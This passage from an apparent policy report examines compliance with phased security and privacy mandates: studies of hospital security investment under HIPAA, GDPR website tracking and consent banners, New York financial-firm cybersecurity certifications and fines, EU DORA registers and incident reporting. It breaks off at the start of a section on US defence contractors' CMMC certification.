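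Security technology seems unlikely to cause breaches, though Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals may attract hackers by advertising their security. They also tested whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy more technology, but accounting for this barely changed the results. A simpler possibility is that hospitals with better monitoring detect more of their breaches.

### A noisy measure and hospitals that choose to go early

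Kwon and Johnson found in 2014 that greater total investment was associated with fewer breaches, the opposite of the Angst result. Part of the reason may be that the two teams counted breaches differently, though both methods are defensible. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 breached hospitals, while Angst and colleagues found 515 in the same databases. The Angst team counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in it, because most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their chain.

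The yearly totals are also erratic. Angst and colleagues list 9 breaches in 2005, 202 in 2006 and 37 in 2007, and real security cannot have changed that much in two years. They cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered. Someone must then decide whether to report a discovered breach, and *To Report or Not Report Health Care Data Breaches* found that the decision depends on that person's education, credentials and experience.

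Noise makes effects hard to see, but self-selection is worse because it can make an effect appear where there is none. Hospitals that invested early chose to do so, and they probably differ from those that waited in ways that no database records, such as how competent their managers are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security product has no effect. Well-run hospitals have a 1% yearly chance of a breach and badly run ones 3%. Four-fifths of the early buyers are well run, and four-fifths of the hospitals that wait are badly run. The early buyers then have a breach rate of 1.4% and the others 2.6%, so the product appears to cut breaches by 46%. If a law then forces the second group to buy it, their rate stays at 2.6%, and a researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that security investment works only when it is voluntary.

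Kwon and Johnson added a correction for self-selection to their 2014 model. It was significant in one of the two versions they published, which suggests that the groups did differ. Such corrections are reliable only if the researchers have accurately modeled who chooses to invest early. Researchers could rule out self-selection only by assigning investment at random, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors, and none of these studies did that.

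Differences between states' laws offer a partial substitute. Some state breach laws exempt encrypted data, which gives hospitals there a reason to encrypt that is unrelated to how well they are run. But the exemption also means that hospitals need not announce the loss of encrypted data, so reported breaches would fall in those states even if just as much data went missing.

There are two possible explanations for the weaker effect of required investment. Hospitals under a mandate may follow the list of required controls instead of thinking about threats, in which case a better rule could recover some of the lost benefit. Or early investors may simply have been better run, and no rule could recover the benefit because the controls never produced it. Either way, a forecaster who applies results from firms that volunteered to firms that had to comply will overestimate the benefit.

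### Rules shaped with industry and rules that force disclosure

The Security Rule reflects a belief that companies know more about their own security than regulators do. Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, calls this approach management-based regulatory delegation. Regulators set broad goals with the industry's help, and each firm writes its own plan to meet them. Thaw treats this as regulatory capture that legislators intentionally build in. Security chiefs of large companies told him how they had taken part in the process, particularly for the Security Rule.

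Thaw compared this approach with state laws that require firms to tell customers about breaches. Because these laws exempt encrypted data, they work more like an order to encrypt than a pure disclosure rule. Health and financial firms were already under federal security rules when the state laws arrived, so they were subject to both, while many other firms had only the state laws. Using breach records from 2000 to 2010, he concluded that the combination prevented breaches substantially better than either kind of regulation alone.

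Thaw's interviews suggest one reason is that the federal rules increased companies' reliance on technical staff, while the disclosure laws reduced it. Firms under a disclosure law alone could concentrate on encrypting the data the law covered and neglect the rest, which Thaw compares to locking the vault and leaving the back window open.

The interviews are useful evidence of how firms respond, but the breach comparison has the same problems as the hospital studies. In addition, disclosure laws created much of the public record of breaches, so counts from before and after a law measure different things. Health and financial firms also differ from retailers in many ways besides regulation.

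### The revision that keeps moving

On 6 January 2025, HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule that would make every specification mandatory. Providers can currently treat some specifications as "addressable", meaning that they can adopt an alternative if they document the reason. Under the proposal, they would also have to encrypt data, use multi-factor authentication, update their risk analysis and audit their own compliance at least once a year, and get yearly written confirmation that their contractors had certain safeguards in place (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*).

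Most of the new requirements would apply 180 days after the rule took effect. *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), by the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health record software, argues that the hardest ones need at least 18 months. It says commenters almost unanimously objected to the 180-day deadline in a consultation that drew more than 4,700 comments. HHS estimated that a yearly compliance audit would take two hours. The association, whose members would bear the cost, estimated the total work for one software company at more than 12,700 hours, but that figure covers far more than the audit.

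In September 2025 the government expected to finish the rule in May 2026. Its 2026 agenda reclassified the rule as a "long-term action" and moved the date to July 2027. Even if HHS meets that date, providers would not have to comply before January 2028, three years after the proposal. Providers that spend money on compliance now may be preparing for requirements that later change or never take effect.

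However, health rules are sometimes finalised after long delays. HHS took two and a half years to finish its last big update, from the proposal in July 2010 to completion in January 2013 (Troutman, 2026). A separate set of changes to HIPAA's privacy rules, proposed at the end of Donald Trump's first term, stalled throughout the Biden administration. HHS finalised it in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing it (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*).

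As of early November 2026, the security revision was still a proposal, and industry was still arguing over its wording. The EHR Association objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the draft requires encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without saying whose standards those are. Thaw's security chiefs had also complained that the word "reasonable" in existing rules was too vague to follow. Naming a standard would make clear which one applies, but HHS has not changed the Security Rule since 2013, so a named standard could be badly out of date before HHS replaced it.

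## The GDPR: two years' notice and a rush in the last month

The GDPR is the EU's law on how organisations collect, share and use personal data, including the identifiers that websites store in cookies. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012 and the EU adopted it in April 2016. It entered into force on 24 May 2016 and became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Unlike the planned revision of the US hospital rules, it became enforceable on schedule. It applies to organisations anywhere in the world that target people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

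The GDPR relies on self-assessment, backed by national regulators who can investigate and fine firms. Firms did not need approval from an outside assessor before the deadline, so those that waited did not risk getting stuck in a queue for one.

Websites provide the clearest evidence of how firms responded, because researchers can load the same page before and after the deadline and record what it does.

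### New policies and banners, the same tracking

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, studied the 500 most visited websites in each of the 28 EU member states. Many sites appear on several countries' lists, which left 6,759 different sites. (The abstract gives 6,579, but the body of the paper uses 6,759 throughout.) They scanned the sites monthly from January to October 2018, with three scans in May, and checked by hand when the software found no privacy policy. For 2016 and 2017 they used old copies of the policies from the Internet Archive.

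Half of the sites updated their privacy policy in the month before 25 May 2018. More than 60% made no change in 2016 or 2017, though this figure is less certain because the archive allowed comparisons for only 860 policies in 2016 and 806 in 2017. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policy since early 2016 updated it in the weeks after 25 May.

This looks like deadline-driven compliance, and it fits the timing model, since a site could write a new policy quickly and without an assessor. But the rush shows when firms did the paperwork and is weaker evidence of when they did the rest of their preparation, because the policy is the last step in preparing for the GDPR. A company that spent 2017 working out what data it held would still have had a good reason to publish its new policy in May 2018, when the rights described in it took effect.

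The scans also measured what the sites did with visitors' data.

| Measure | January 2018 | After 25 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| Sites with a cookie consent notice | 46.1% | 62.1% |
| Policies that mention "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using data without consent | 7% | 19.2% |
| Average number of tracking services per site | 3.5 | no significant change |

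Sites changed their visible documents much more than their tracking. Degeling and colleagues found only 37 sites, about one in 180, that had started asking for consent before tracking visitors. Another 146 had stopped using trackers. After the deadline, improvement nearly stopped, and by October only 63.2% of sites had a consent notice.

Some of the gap had technical causes. Degeling and colleagues tested 28 software packages that sites used to show consent notices, and many could display a notice but could not block any cookies. Browsers also prevent a website from deleting another company's cookies, so if a visitor withdrew consent, the site depended on each advertising firm to provide an opt-out.

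Other sites only appeared to comply. The law exempts cookies that are strictly necessary for a site to work, and one major US television network classified Google's advertising and analytics cookies as necessary. An online marketing site bought an elaborate consent tool and then declared all its cookies necessary, so visitors could not refuse any of them.

### Websites dropped vendors and then added others

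*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022; a different Johnson from the one behind the hospital studies) looked more closely at the days around the deadline. It followed more than 27,000 of the most popular websites in the EU, the US, Canada and worldwide. Software opened each homepage as if from France and listed every outside company the browser contacted. These vendors supply advertisements, visitor statistics, videos, fonts and similar services, and many receive data that can identify the visitor. The first scan ran on 23 and 24 May 2018, and 13 more followed by the end of the year.

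One week after the GDPR's 25 May deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Three quarters of that fall happened between the first scan and the second, which began on the day of the deadline. Other researchers' data from before the deadline show vendor use holding steady or rising slightly, so few sites seem to have made cuts early. Degeling and colleagues probably missed this dip because they compared January with June, and growth earlier in the year and some recovery by June could have hidden it.

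By the end of 2018 the average site was using as many vendors as before. The table gives the four largest categories.

| Vendor category | Average per site before the date | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% |
| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% |

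The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, stresses that the effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. The table supports only a modest version of this claim. About a quarter of the initial fall in advertising vendors remained at the end of the year, roughly the same share as for social media vendors. Advertising kept the largest reduction of the four categories mainly because its initial fall was the largest. Regulators' attention may explain the size of that first cut, but sites reversed most of it within seven months.

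The study also has no control group, because the GDPR affected how sites everywhere treated European visitors. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline. If that growth had continued, the average site would have reached about 15 vendors by December instead of returning to 14.5, so the GDPR may have had a small lasting effect despite the rebound.

### The missing fines

Sites had little reason to fear punishment in 2018. Regulators criticised the industry's practices several times, but the first fines over cookies came in December 2020, when the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. A shortage of inspectors weakened the mandate. According to Johnson and colleagues, 21 of 30 national regulators said in a survey that they lacked the staff, money and technology they needed.

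In an earlier draft of *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) argued that the rebound happened partly because firms came to expect less enforcement. Consistent with this, sites whose visitors came mostly from countries with lax regulators were back to their old number of vendors by July, while sites in the strictest countries took until the end of the year.

The 2022 version is more cautious and attributes the rebound to changing industry norms and ordinary growth in the vendor market. When the model included other site characteristics, a regulator's strictness had no detectable link to how fast vendors returned. The measure of strictness also came from a 2008 survey, ten years before the GDPR applied. The draft reports that only a third of the links that sites cut in the first week had returned by December. Most of the rebound came from sites linking to vendors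 they had not used before.

Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all European, which is better evidence that the threat of fines mattered. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the reason is how the fine is calculated. A site with 5% of its visitors in the EU risks 4% of its worldwide revenue to protect what it earns from that 5%, so it has much less to gain from breaking the rule relative to the fine.

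The cuts also favoured the largest companies. Among sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. A standard measure of market concentration rose by 17% in the first week. The GDPR was meant to limit the sharing of personal data, but it also left Google and Facebook with a larger share of the data that sites still passed on, at least for a few months.

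### What consent pop-ups asked for

By 2019 many sites had handed the problem to consent management platforms, companies that supply ready-made consent pop-ups. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the five most common platforms on the 10,000 most popular UK websites. In September 2019 their software read 680 pop-ups and checked three conditions:

- The visitor has to take a clear action to consent, such as clicking a button. Scrolling down the page or closing the pop-up does not count.
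- Rejecting all tracking takes no more clicks than accepting all of it.
- No optional box is ticked in advance.

Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three conditions. About a third treated actions such as scrolling, or merely visiting the site, as consent. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 56% ticked optional boxes in advance. The conditions are the minimum that software can check, so the share that complied fully with the law was probably lower. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used the QuantCast platform, although most QuantCast sites failed.

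These design choices affect what people agree to. Nouwens and colleagues paid 40 volunteers in the US to install a browser extension that showed them different pop-ups as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, and 93% of interactions never went past that page. The volunteers were few and mostly students, but each saw every design, which makes the comparison fairly reliable.

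The experiment also helps to explain why so many sites held out. About a third of the volunteers' answers were refusals, and Johnson and colleagues cite research that advertisements sell for about half as much without cookie identifiers. If a site earned all its revenue from advertising and a third of its visitors refused when the choice was fair, it would lose about a sixth of its revenue, roughly four times the 4% fine. QuantCast reported that more than 90% of users consented under the designs then in use. Even if only 10% refused, the site would lose 5% of its revenue.

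For a small site the €20 million ceiling is a much larger threat in theory, but CNIL's fine for the newspaper site lefigaro.fr in 2021 was €50,000. A regulator can also order a site to stop the violation, and bad publicity can do further damage. Still, so small a fine suggests that sites that depend on advertising had a strong financial reason to wait until a regulator took action against them. Many sites depend on advertising much less. The median site in the study by Johnson and colleagues had one advertisement on its homepage.

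### What moved the banners after 2018

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share that offered a visible way to reject cookies as well as accept them rose from 2.9% to 30.7% by the end of that period, six years after the GDPR became enforceable.

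The exact level is doubtful. The archives captured only about half of the banners that a manual check found. The software also failed to flag about a third of the banners without a reject option, which could make the 30.7% too high. The two results can't be combined into a trend, because the samples differ so much and this test is looser than the one Nouwens and colleagues used, accepting a reject option on any page of the banner. A later study by Nouwens and colleagues, covering several countries, found that 15% of pop-ups met their minimum conditions. The rise within Dimova's sample is more trustworthy than any single level, because the same method tracked the same sites.

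In France, CNIL published guidance on cookies in 2020 and gave sites until March 2021 to follow it. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in compliance after either date. On 31 December 2021, CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022 the number of compliant French sites had risen by 16%, and a further 22% became compliant by September, after Google announced a new banner in April. The improvement lasted, and 42% of the French sites had a reject option in 2024. The French sample is small, with 81 sites that had a banner throughout, and Toubiana, a co-author, works for CNIL, whose fines the study credits for the improvement.

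Complaints had a similar effect. In May 2021 the privacy campaign group noyb wrote to 500 websites that used the OneTrust consent platform and threatened formal complaints. By August, 42% of them had fixed their banners. Across all the OneTrust sites in Dimova's data, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% at the end of 2022.

The comparison between countries is less clear. Compliance was higher in countries whose regulators took more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42), but it was more strongly correlated with whether regulators had published guidance (0.62). That seems to contradict the French case. However, a country that publishes guidance may also have a more active regulator or a public that cares more about privacy, and with only 23 countries, a few unusual ones can shift the result. Denmark had the highest share of sites with a reject option in 2024, at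 61%, with 15 cases and no recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no cases and no guidance, perhaps because big international firms had changed their banners everywhere.

Sites also learn from rulings what the law requires. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that most websites comply quickly once a ruling condemns a particular banner design, and that doubtful designs spread where no ruling exists. Pre-ticked boxes were common until the EU's highest court ruled against them in 2019. Some of the compliance that looks like fear of fines may therefore come from clearer rules. However, the French guidance had already explained the rule, and sites changed little until CNIL issued a fine.

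Over the same period, the share of websites using a consent platform rose from 12% to 40%. Using a platform did not guarantee a reject option, because site owners choose the settings. In 2024, 55% of Cookiebot banners had one, compared with 13% of Cookies Consent banners and 27% of banners that did not come from a platform.

### What a website scan cannot see

The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the rules and deals with the regulator. Organisations must also keep records of how they process personal data, and let people see, correct and delete the data held about them. They must report most breaches to the regulator, normally within 72 hours.

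A scanner loads a public page and records its text, its cookies and the companies the browser contacts. It does not capture the record of processing, which stays inside the firm, or breach reports, which go to the regulator, and it captures almost nothing of a data protection officer's work. A firm could have hired a capable privacy team in 2017 and still appear in the scans as a site with too many trackers.

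There are a few hints of such changes. Between January and May 2018 the share of privacy policies that mentioned a data protection officer rose by nine percentage points. Degeling and colleagues also found that the share of sites using HTTPS by default, which encrypts traffic between the visitor and the site, rose from 60% in December 2017 to 80% in November 2018. That share was already rising before the GDPR, but between early May and June it grew about twice as fast as in an average month. It kept growing afterwards, whereas the cuts in vendors were reversed.

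Compliance is also likely to be better inside firms than on their websites. A data protection officer costs a salary and a record of processing takes staff time, but neither reduces sales, whereas an honest consent banner can. Websites funded by advertising are therefore close to a worst case for the GDPR, and their compliance rate is a poor guide to compliance at banks or hospitals.

But organizations may also neglect work that a scanner cannot see, as most of the US health providers that HHS audited neglected risk analyses. A mention of a data protection officer does not show whether the officer has any time or authority. The GDPR's effects inside organizations could be much better than the scans suggest, or worse.

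### Plans to simplify the rules

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several related laws. The proposal included a signal that browsers would send to every website with the user's choice about tracking, which could have replaced most banners. Dimova and colleagues favour such a signal because regulators could check one standard more easily than thousands of different designs. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the signal from its draft in June 2026 after heavy lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026).

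The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. After a visitor refuses cookies, a site would have to wait four months before asking again, and some cookies, such as those that measure advertisements chosen to match the page, would no longer need consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would also state in the law that developers may rely on legitimate interest, instead of consent, to train AI on personal data.

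None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), and the two sides must then negotiate. Until they finish, a site that has ignored the consent rules since 2018 has one more reason to leave its banner unchanged, because some of the cookies it should be asking about may soon need no consent.

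## Financial firms: signed certifications, data registers and incident reports

Banks and insurers are an easier test of a phased mandate than websites funded by advertising, partly because supervisors can already examine them. Every year since 2018, New York has also required its banks, insurers and other licensed financial firms to send its Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) a signed certification that they comply with its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500. The firms assess their own compliance, as US health providers do, but an incorrect certification is itself a violation.

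Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), supervisors instead collect structured data from every firm and check it automatically. Both regimes also require firms to report serious incidents within hours or days.

### New York's stages and signatures

Part 500 took effect on 1 March 2017 with a two-year implementation period, according to the NYDFS memo *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (Vullo, 2018). The first duties applied after 180 days, in August 2017. Multi-factor authentication followed after one year, more duties after 18 months, and the last after two years, in March 2019. Firms filed their first certificates in February 2018, before much of the regulation applied to them.

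NYDFS amended the regulation in November 2023 and phased in the changes up to November 2025. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer now both sign the certification. A firm that has not materially complied can instead file an acknowledgement that lists the sections it failed to meet. No outside assessor has to confirm either document.

### Three firms that certified too much

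In June 2020 an intruder got into a mailbox that EyeMed Vision Care, a vision insurer, used to enrol customers. Nine employees shared one weak password for the mailbox, which held personal data going back six years. EyeMed had certified compliance for 2017, 2018 and 2019, and it later certified 2020. NYDFS concluded in a 2022 consent order, *In the Matter of EyeMed Vision Care LLC*, that all four certificates were improper.

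Multi-factor authentication had been required since March 2018. EyeMed moved to a new email system that December without it, started adding it in March 2020 and finished in September 2020, about two and a half years late. The shared mailbox did not yet have it when the intruder got in. EyeMed had also never carried out a risk assessment that met the regulation's requirements. It had paid outside firms to audit its IT controls and review its business risks, but none of their work covered the customer data in that mailbox.

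EyeMed signed the first certificate two weeks before the multi-factor duty began, so NYDFS must have objected to that one for another reason, most likely the missing risk assessment. The last certificate is harder to excuse because EyeMed filed it in April 2021, six months after reporting the breach to NYDFS, and still had no adequate risk assessment. The company maintained that it had certified in good faith, but it still paid $4.5 million, which it could not claim from an insurer or deduct from its taxes.

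In a routine examination in 2020, NYDFS examiners found that Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine, had failed to properly investigate an incident that exposed private data, had not reported it, and had no comprehensive risk assessment. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, reported that the company filed its certificate for 2019 during the examination. The certificate came from its chief information security officer, according to Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021). The company paid a $1.5 million penalty.

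Healthplex, an insurance agent and claims adjuster, certified compliance for each year from 2018 to 2021. According to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*, it had no policy for deleting old data from its email system, and it left multi-factor authentication off for web access after moving to that system in 2021. An intruder reached a mailbox with more than 100,000 emails. The National Law Review reported that Healthplex waited over four months to tell NYDFS. In August 2025, Healthplex agreed to pay $2 million and hire an outside auditor.

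EyeMed and Healthplex both had a gap in the same control after changing email systems. An annual certificate is a poor guide to whether a control is still in place if a routine migration can remove it in an afternoon. Healthplex got an outside auditor only as part of its punishment, which reverses the usual sequence. If NYDFS had required an audit earlier, the auditor might have found the gap, though EyeMed's experience with outside reviewers shows that this is far from certain.

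These cases don't show how common false certificates are. NYDFS usually finds them while investigating a breach, so a firm with the same gaps but no breach is probably still certifying. The fines do give a rough idea of the incentive to comply. Suppose a firm saves $100,000 a year (an invented figure) by skipping a proper risk assessment, or $400,000 over four years. A $4.5 million fine outweighs that saving if the chance of being caught is more than about 9%. With Healthplex's fine, the chance has to be more than 20%. A breach also has its own costs, but a firm that doesn't expect one will ignore both those costs and the fine.

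Fines can take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. In August 2026 NYDFS fined Order Express $250,000, mainly over its risk assessment. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) estimates that the fine was at least 3.3% of the company's revenue. That is not far below the GDPR's 4% maximum.

### DORA's trial run and the first real registers

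DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies across the EU. Each firm must keep a structured list of its contracts with technology suppliers, called a register of information, and submit it to its national supervisor every year. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to identify the suppliers the whole sector depends on.

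Firms nominally had two years to prepare, but the EU did not adopt the technical standard for the register until 29 November 2024, seven weeks before DORA applied. A further standard, on suppliers that subcontract their work, took effect only in July 2025. The European Commission had rejected its first draft because it went beyond what DORA allowed, according to Annerton's *DORA-Monitor #1/2025* (2025), a German law firm's newsletter. So for some duties, firms had only a few weeks with the final rules before DORA applied, or none.

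The supervisors ran a trial collection of registers in 2024 to help firms prepare. A trial should reward anticipatory compliance, since firms that take part can find their mistakes before they count, but the supervisors then changed the templates and the data checks. According to AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), they also gave little notice that they were withdrawing the trial's software tool, which left firms to build their own. AFME is a lobby group for banks, so it has reason to stress the regulators' mistakes. If its account is right, though, some firms that started early did part of the work twice, which makes b, the benefit of being early in the timing model, negative.

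The first real submissions, in spring 2025, went badly for both authorities and firms. BaFin, the German supervisor, had such technical trouble that it moved its deadline from 11 to 28 April and let firms correct errors without penalty in the meantime. AFME complained that some supervisors rejected files before reviewing them in full. Many common errors were minor, such as a misplaced capital letter.

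The best before-and-after figures come from the Netherlands. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, reports in *DORA-update 7* (2026) that the European Banking Authority accepted 40% of the registers from AFM-supervised firms in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The 2025 rate was that low even though the AFM had converted the firms' spreadsheets into the required file format.

Learning may explain only part of that jump. The AFM credits experience, along with the outside service providers that many firms hired to convert files and complete the registers. It also let firms resubmit as often as they needed to in 2026, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing. If every attempt had the same 40% chance of success as in 2025, independently of the others, 95% of firms would get through within six attempts without understanding the rules any better. This overstates the effect of resubmission, because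 real firms learn from a rejection. The AFM also extended the second deadline by a week, to 31 March 2026, and gave firms that had filed by then another month to submit an improved version.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that a register is accurate. The checks look for missing fields, wrong codes and tables that do not match, so a register that leaves out a supplier could pass them all. Passing has become harder, though. In Luxembourg, the supervisor applied the same checks to more fields in 2026, and CSSF's *DORA* (2026) warned firms that a register accepted the year before might now fail.

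The registers are imperfect but have already been useful. In November 2025 the supervisory authorities used them to designate nineteen technology suppliers as critical to EU finance (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The authorities can now inspect these suppliers directly.

Inside the firms, progress looks more uneven. The AFM reviewed firms' written policies in 2025 and found that some required policies were missing and others fell short of the rules. Most firms could detect disruptions in time but were often weaker at preventing them, especially at controlling access to systems and installing security patches. Patching was also one of the most common failures in Verizon's payment card data. Annerton, drawing on early German audits, describes firms that copied the law almost word for word into their internal policies without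 adapting it to their own risks. HHS's auditors had found a similar problem at a US health provider that used a template.

In 2025 the first financial firms began a better kind of check, in which hired attackers imitate real hackers under a supervisor's watch. A firm receives an attestation for completing the test, even if the attackers get in. But the supervisor also receives the results and the repair plan and can follow up on them, so the requirement is much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

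### Incident reports and who starts the clock

Incident reports could, in principle, show regulators what certificates and registers miss. The rules differ most in what starts the clock.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Part 500 | 72 hours | the firm determines that a reportable event has occurred |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for public companies, 2023 | four business days | the firm determines that the incident is material to investors |
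| DORA | four hours, and at most 24 hours after detection | the firm classifies the incident as major |

In New York and under the SEC rule, the reporting deadline runs from the firm's own judgement, so a slow investigation delays the deadline, although the SEC expects companies to decide without unreasonable delay. DORA's 24-hour limit removes much of this freedom if the firm is honest about when it detected the incident. The same choice of what starts the deadline arises for incident reports under California's and New York's AI laws.

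Some firms miss even generous deadlines. The insurer Delta Dental confirmed on 6 July 2023 that thieves had taken files from it but did not tell NYDFS until 15 December, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It settled in April 2026 for $2.25 million, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). National Securities, a broker that paid $3 million in 2021, had reported two incidents to other regulators but not to NYDFS, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That looks more like disorganisation than concealment, since a firm hiding a breach would be unlikely to report it to other regulators.

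EU firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, the first year of DORA, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The AFM received only 65 from the firms it supervises, and treated the low number as a reason for them to check their reporting processes. Pillsbury similarly interprets the first EU-wide report as treating the number of incidents as a sign of mature reporting. If so, a rise in reports over the next few years could mean more failures or better compliance.

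For *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, published by the think tank CSIS, a law student interviewed more than a dozen security chiefs, lawyers, officials and other experts about the SEC rule's first year. They all agreed that the rule had strengthened compliance processes and made boards pay attention. Three lawyers described companies rehearsing a cyberattack for hours at annual board meetings, after previously doing so briefly or not at all. But the interviews produced no evidence that companies were spending more on security itself.

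One security chief had used the rule to win a larger budget, better pay and liability insurance. Another was swamped with questions from auditors, lawyers and the board, which the security team spent its time answering. Interviewees also thought companies were over-reporting, because nobody wanted to commit to a definition of "material" that might later be held against them. A dozen interviews cannot show which experience was more typical, and a year is a short time for budgets to change. Still, the interviewees work with the rule every day, and they could point to new meetings and paperwork but not to new defences.

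A firm that reports an incident promptly may still misstate when it discovered it. In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) studied 250 incidents that US firms disclosed under state breach laws between 2010 and 2021. These laws give firms a limited time to disclose, and regulators often rely on the firm's own discovery date. Lin and She could not observe the true date, so they looked for signs that managers knew of the incident before the reported one. Insiders' sales of company shares rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery and then fell back to normal.

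Insiders made extra sales, averaging about $1 million, before 24% of the incidents. Similar firms in the same industry that had not been attacked showed no comparable rise. The insiders who sold avoided a loss of 4.8% over the following 180 days. Firms with these suspicious sales also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail, which fits the idea that they had given themselves extra time.

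The 24% is not the share of firms that lied. Some of those sales were probably coincidence, and a manager can know about a breach without the legal department having recorded a discovery. The method would also miss a firm that misstated the date without backdating or selling anything. The pattern across firms is more reliable. Suspicious dates were more common when the incident was severe and the firm faced a disclosure deadline, and less common when the firm had strong internal controls or a high risk of being sued. A tighter deadline may therefore speed up disclosure but make the reported dates less accurate, unless somebody checks them.

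### What a personal signature adds

Nobody seems to have compared firms whose executives had to sign with similar firms whose executives did not, so the evidence on signatures is indirect.

Signed certifications clearly make punishment easier. A regulator can prove a certificate wrong by showing that one control was missing on one date, without having to argue that the company's security was unreasonable. Two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million after one incident that happened before they had finished rolling out multi-factor authentication and another that happened because they had configured it wrongly. Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* argues that NYDFS might have forgiven both as ordinary delays and mistakes, but would not tolerate what it saw as a false certification.

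It is much less clear that having to sign made anyone look harder beforehand. Residential Mortgage Services certified while examiners were already at work, and EyeMed certified again after its own breach. But these are the failures, and companies don't publicize cases where an executive refused to sign until the engineers had fixed the problem. Such cases must happen sometimes, and the bigger budget the security chief got under the SEC rule is one hint of how they might.

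The strictness of the original rule may also have made it less effective. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit pointed out after the EyeMed case that filing in good faith was not enough. Large firms almost always have a lapse somewhere, so a certification could be wrong however carefully staff had checked, which gave executives less reason to pay for the checking. Firms could not avoid the risk by not filing. NYDFS penalised an insurance agency for filing no certificate for 2018 and 2019 as well as for a wrong one for 2020, according to the National Law Review. The 2023 amendments improve on this by requiring firms to certify only material compliance and giving them a lawful way to admit that they fall short.

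Signing a certification also carries less personal risk than it appears to, because in all these cases the company paid the fine. The best-known attempt to hold an individual liable was the SEC's lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, partly over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

Signatures seem mainly to make the consequences of being caught worse, and they change conduct only as far as firms expect someone to check. Lin and She's result on litigation risk supports this, as does the Gujarat trial of re-checked audits. The same doubt applies to the scores that US defence contractors report for themselves. NYDFS could test this at little expense by publishing how many firms file the new acknowledgement of non-compliance. If almost no New York firm admits to falling short, the most likely reason is that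 the people signing still aren't checking, because Verizon found lapses to be very common among card businesses, although it applied a stricter standard than material compliance.

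## US defence contractors: self-reported scores, too few assessors and a suspended deadline

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, and many of them keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Some of it is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government may not publish, such as technical data about weapons. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, contractors that handle CUI have had to meet a federal security standard since 2017, and for eight years the Pentagon largely relied on them to report whether they did. The standard, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has 110 requirements, including staff training and two-factor login.

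The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check these reports. For most contractors, it phases in checks on existing security duties without adding new ones. A contractor that waited for CMMC before fixing its systems was therefore already years late. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside checks, four months before most of them were due to start.

### What contractors reported and what others found

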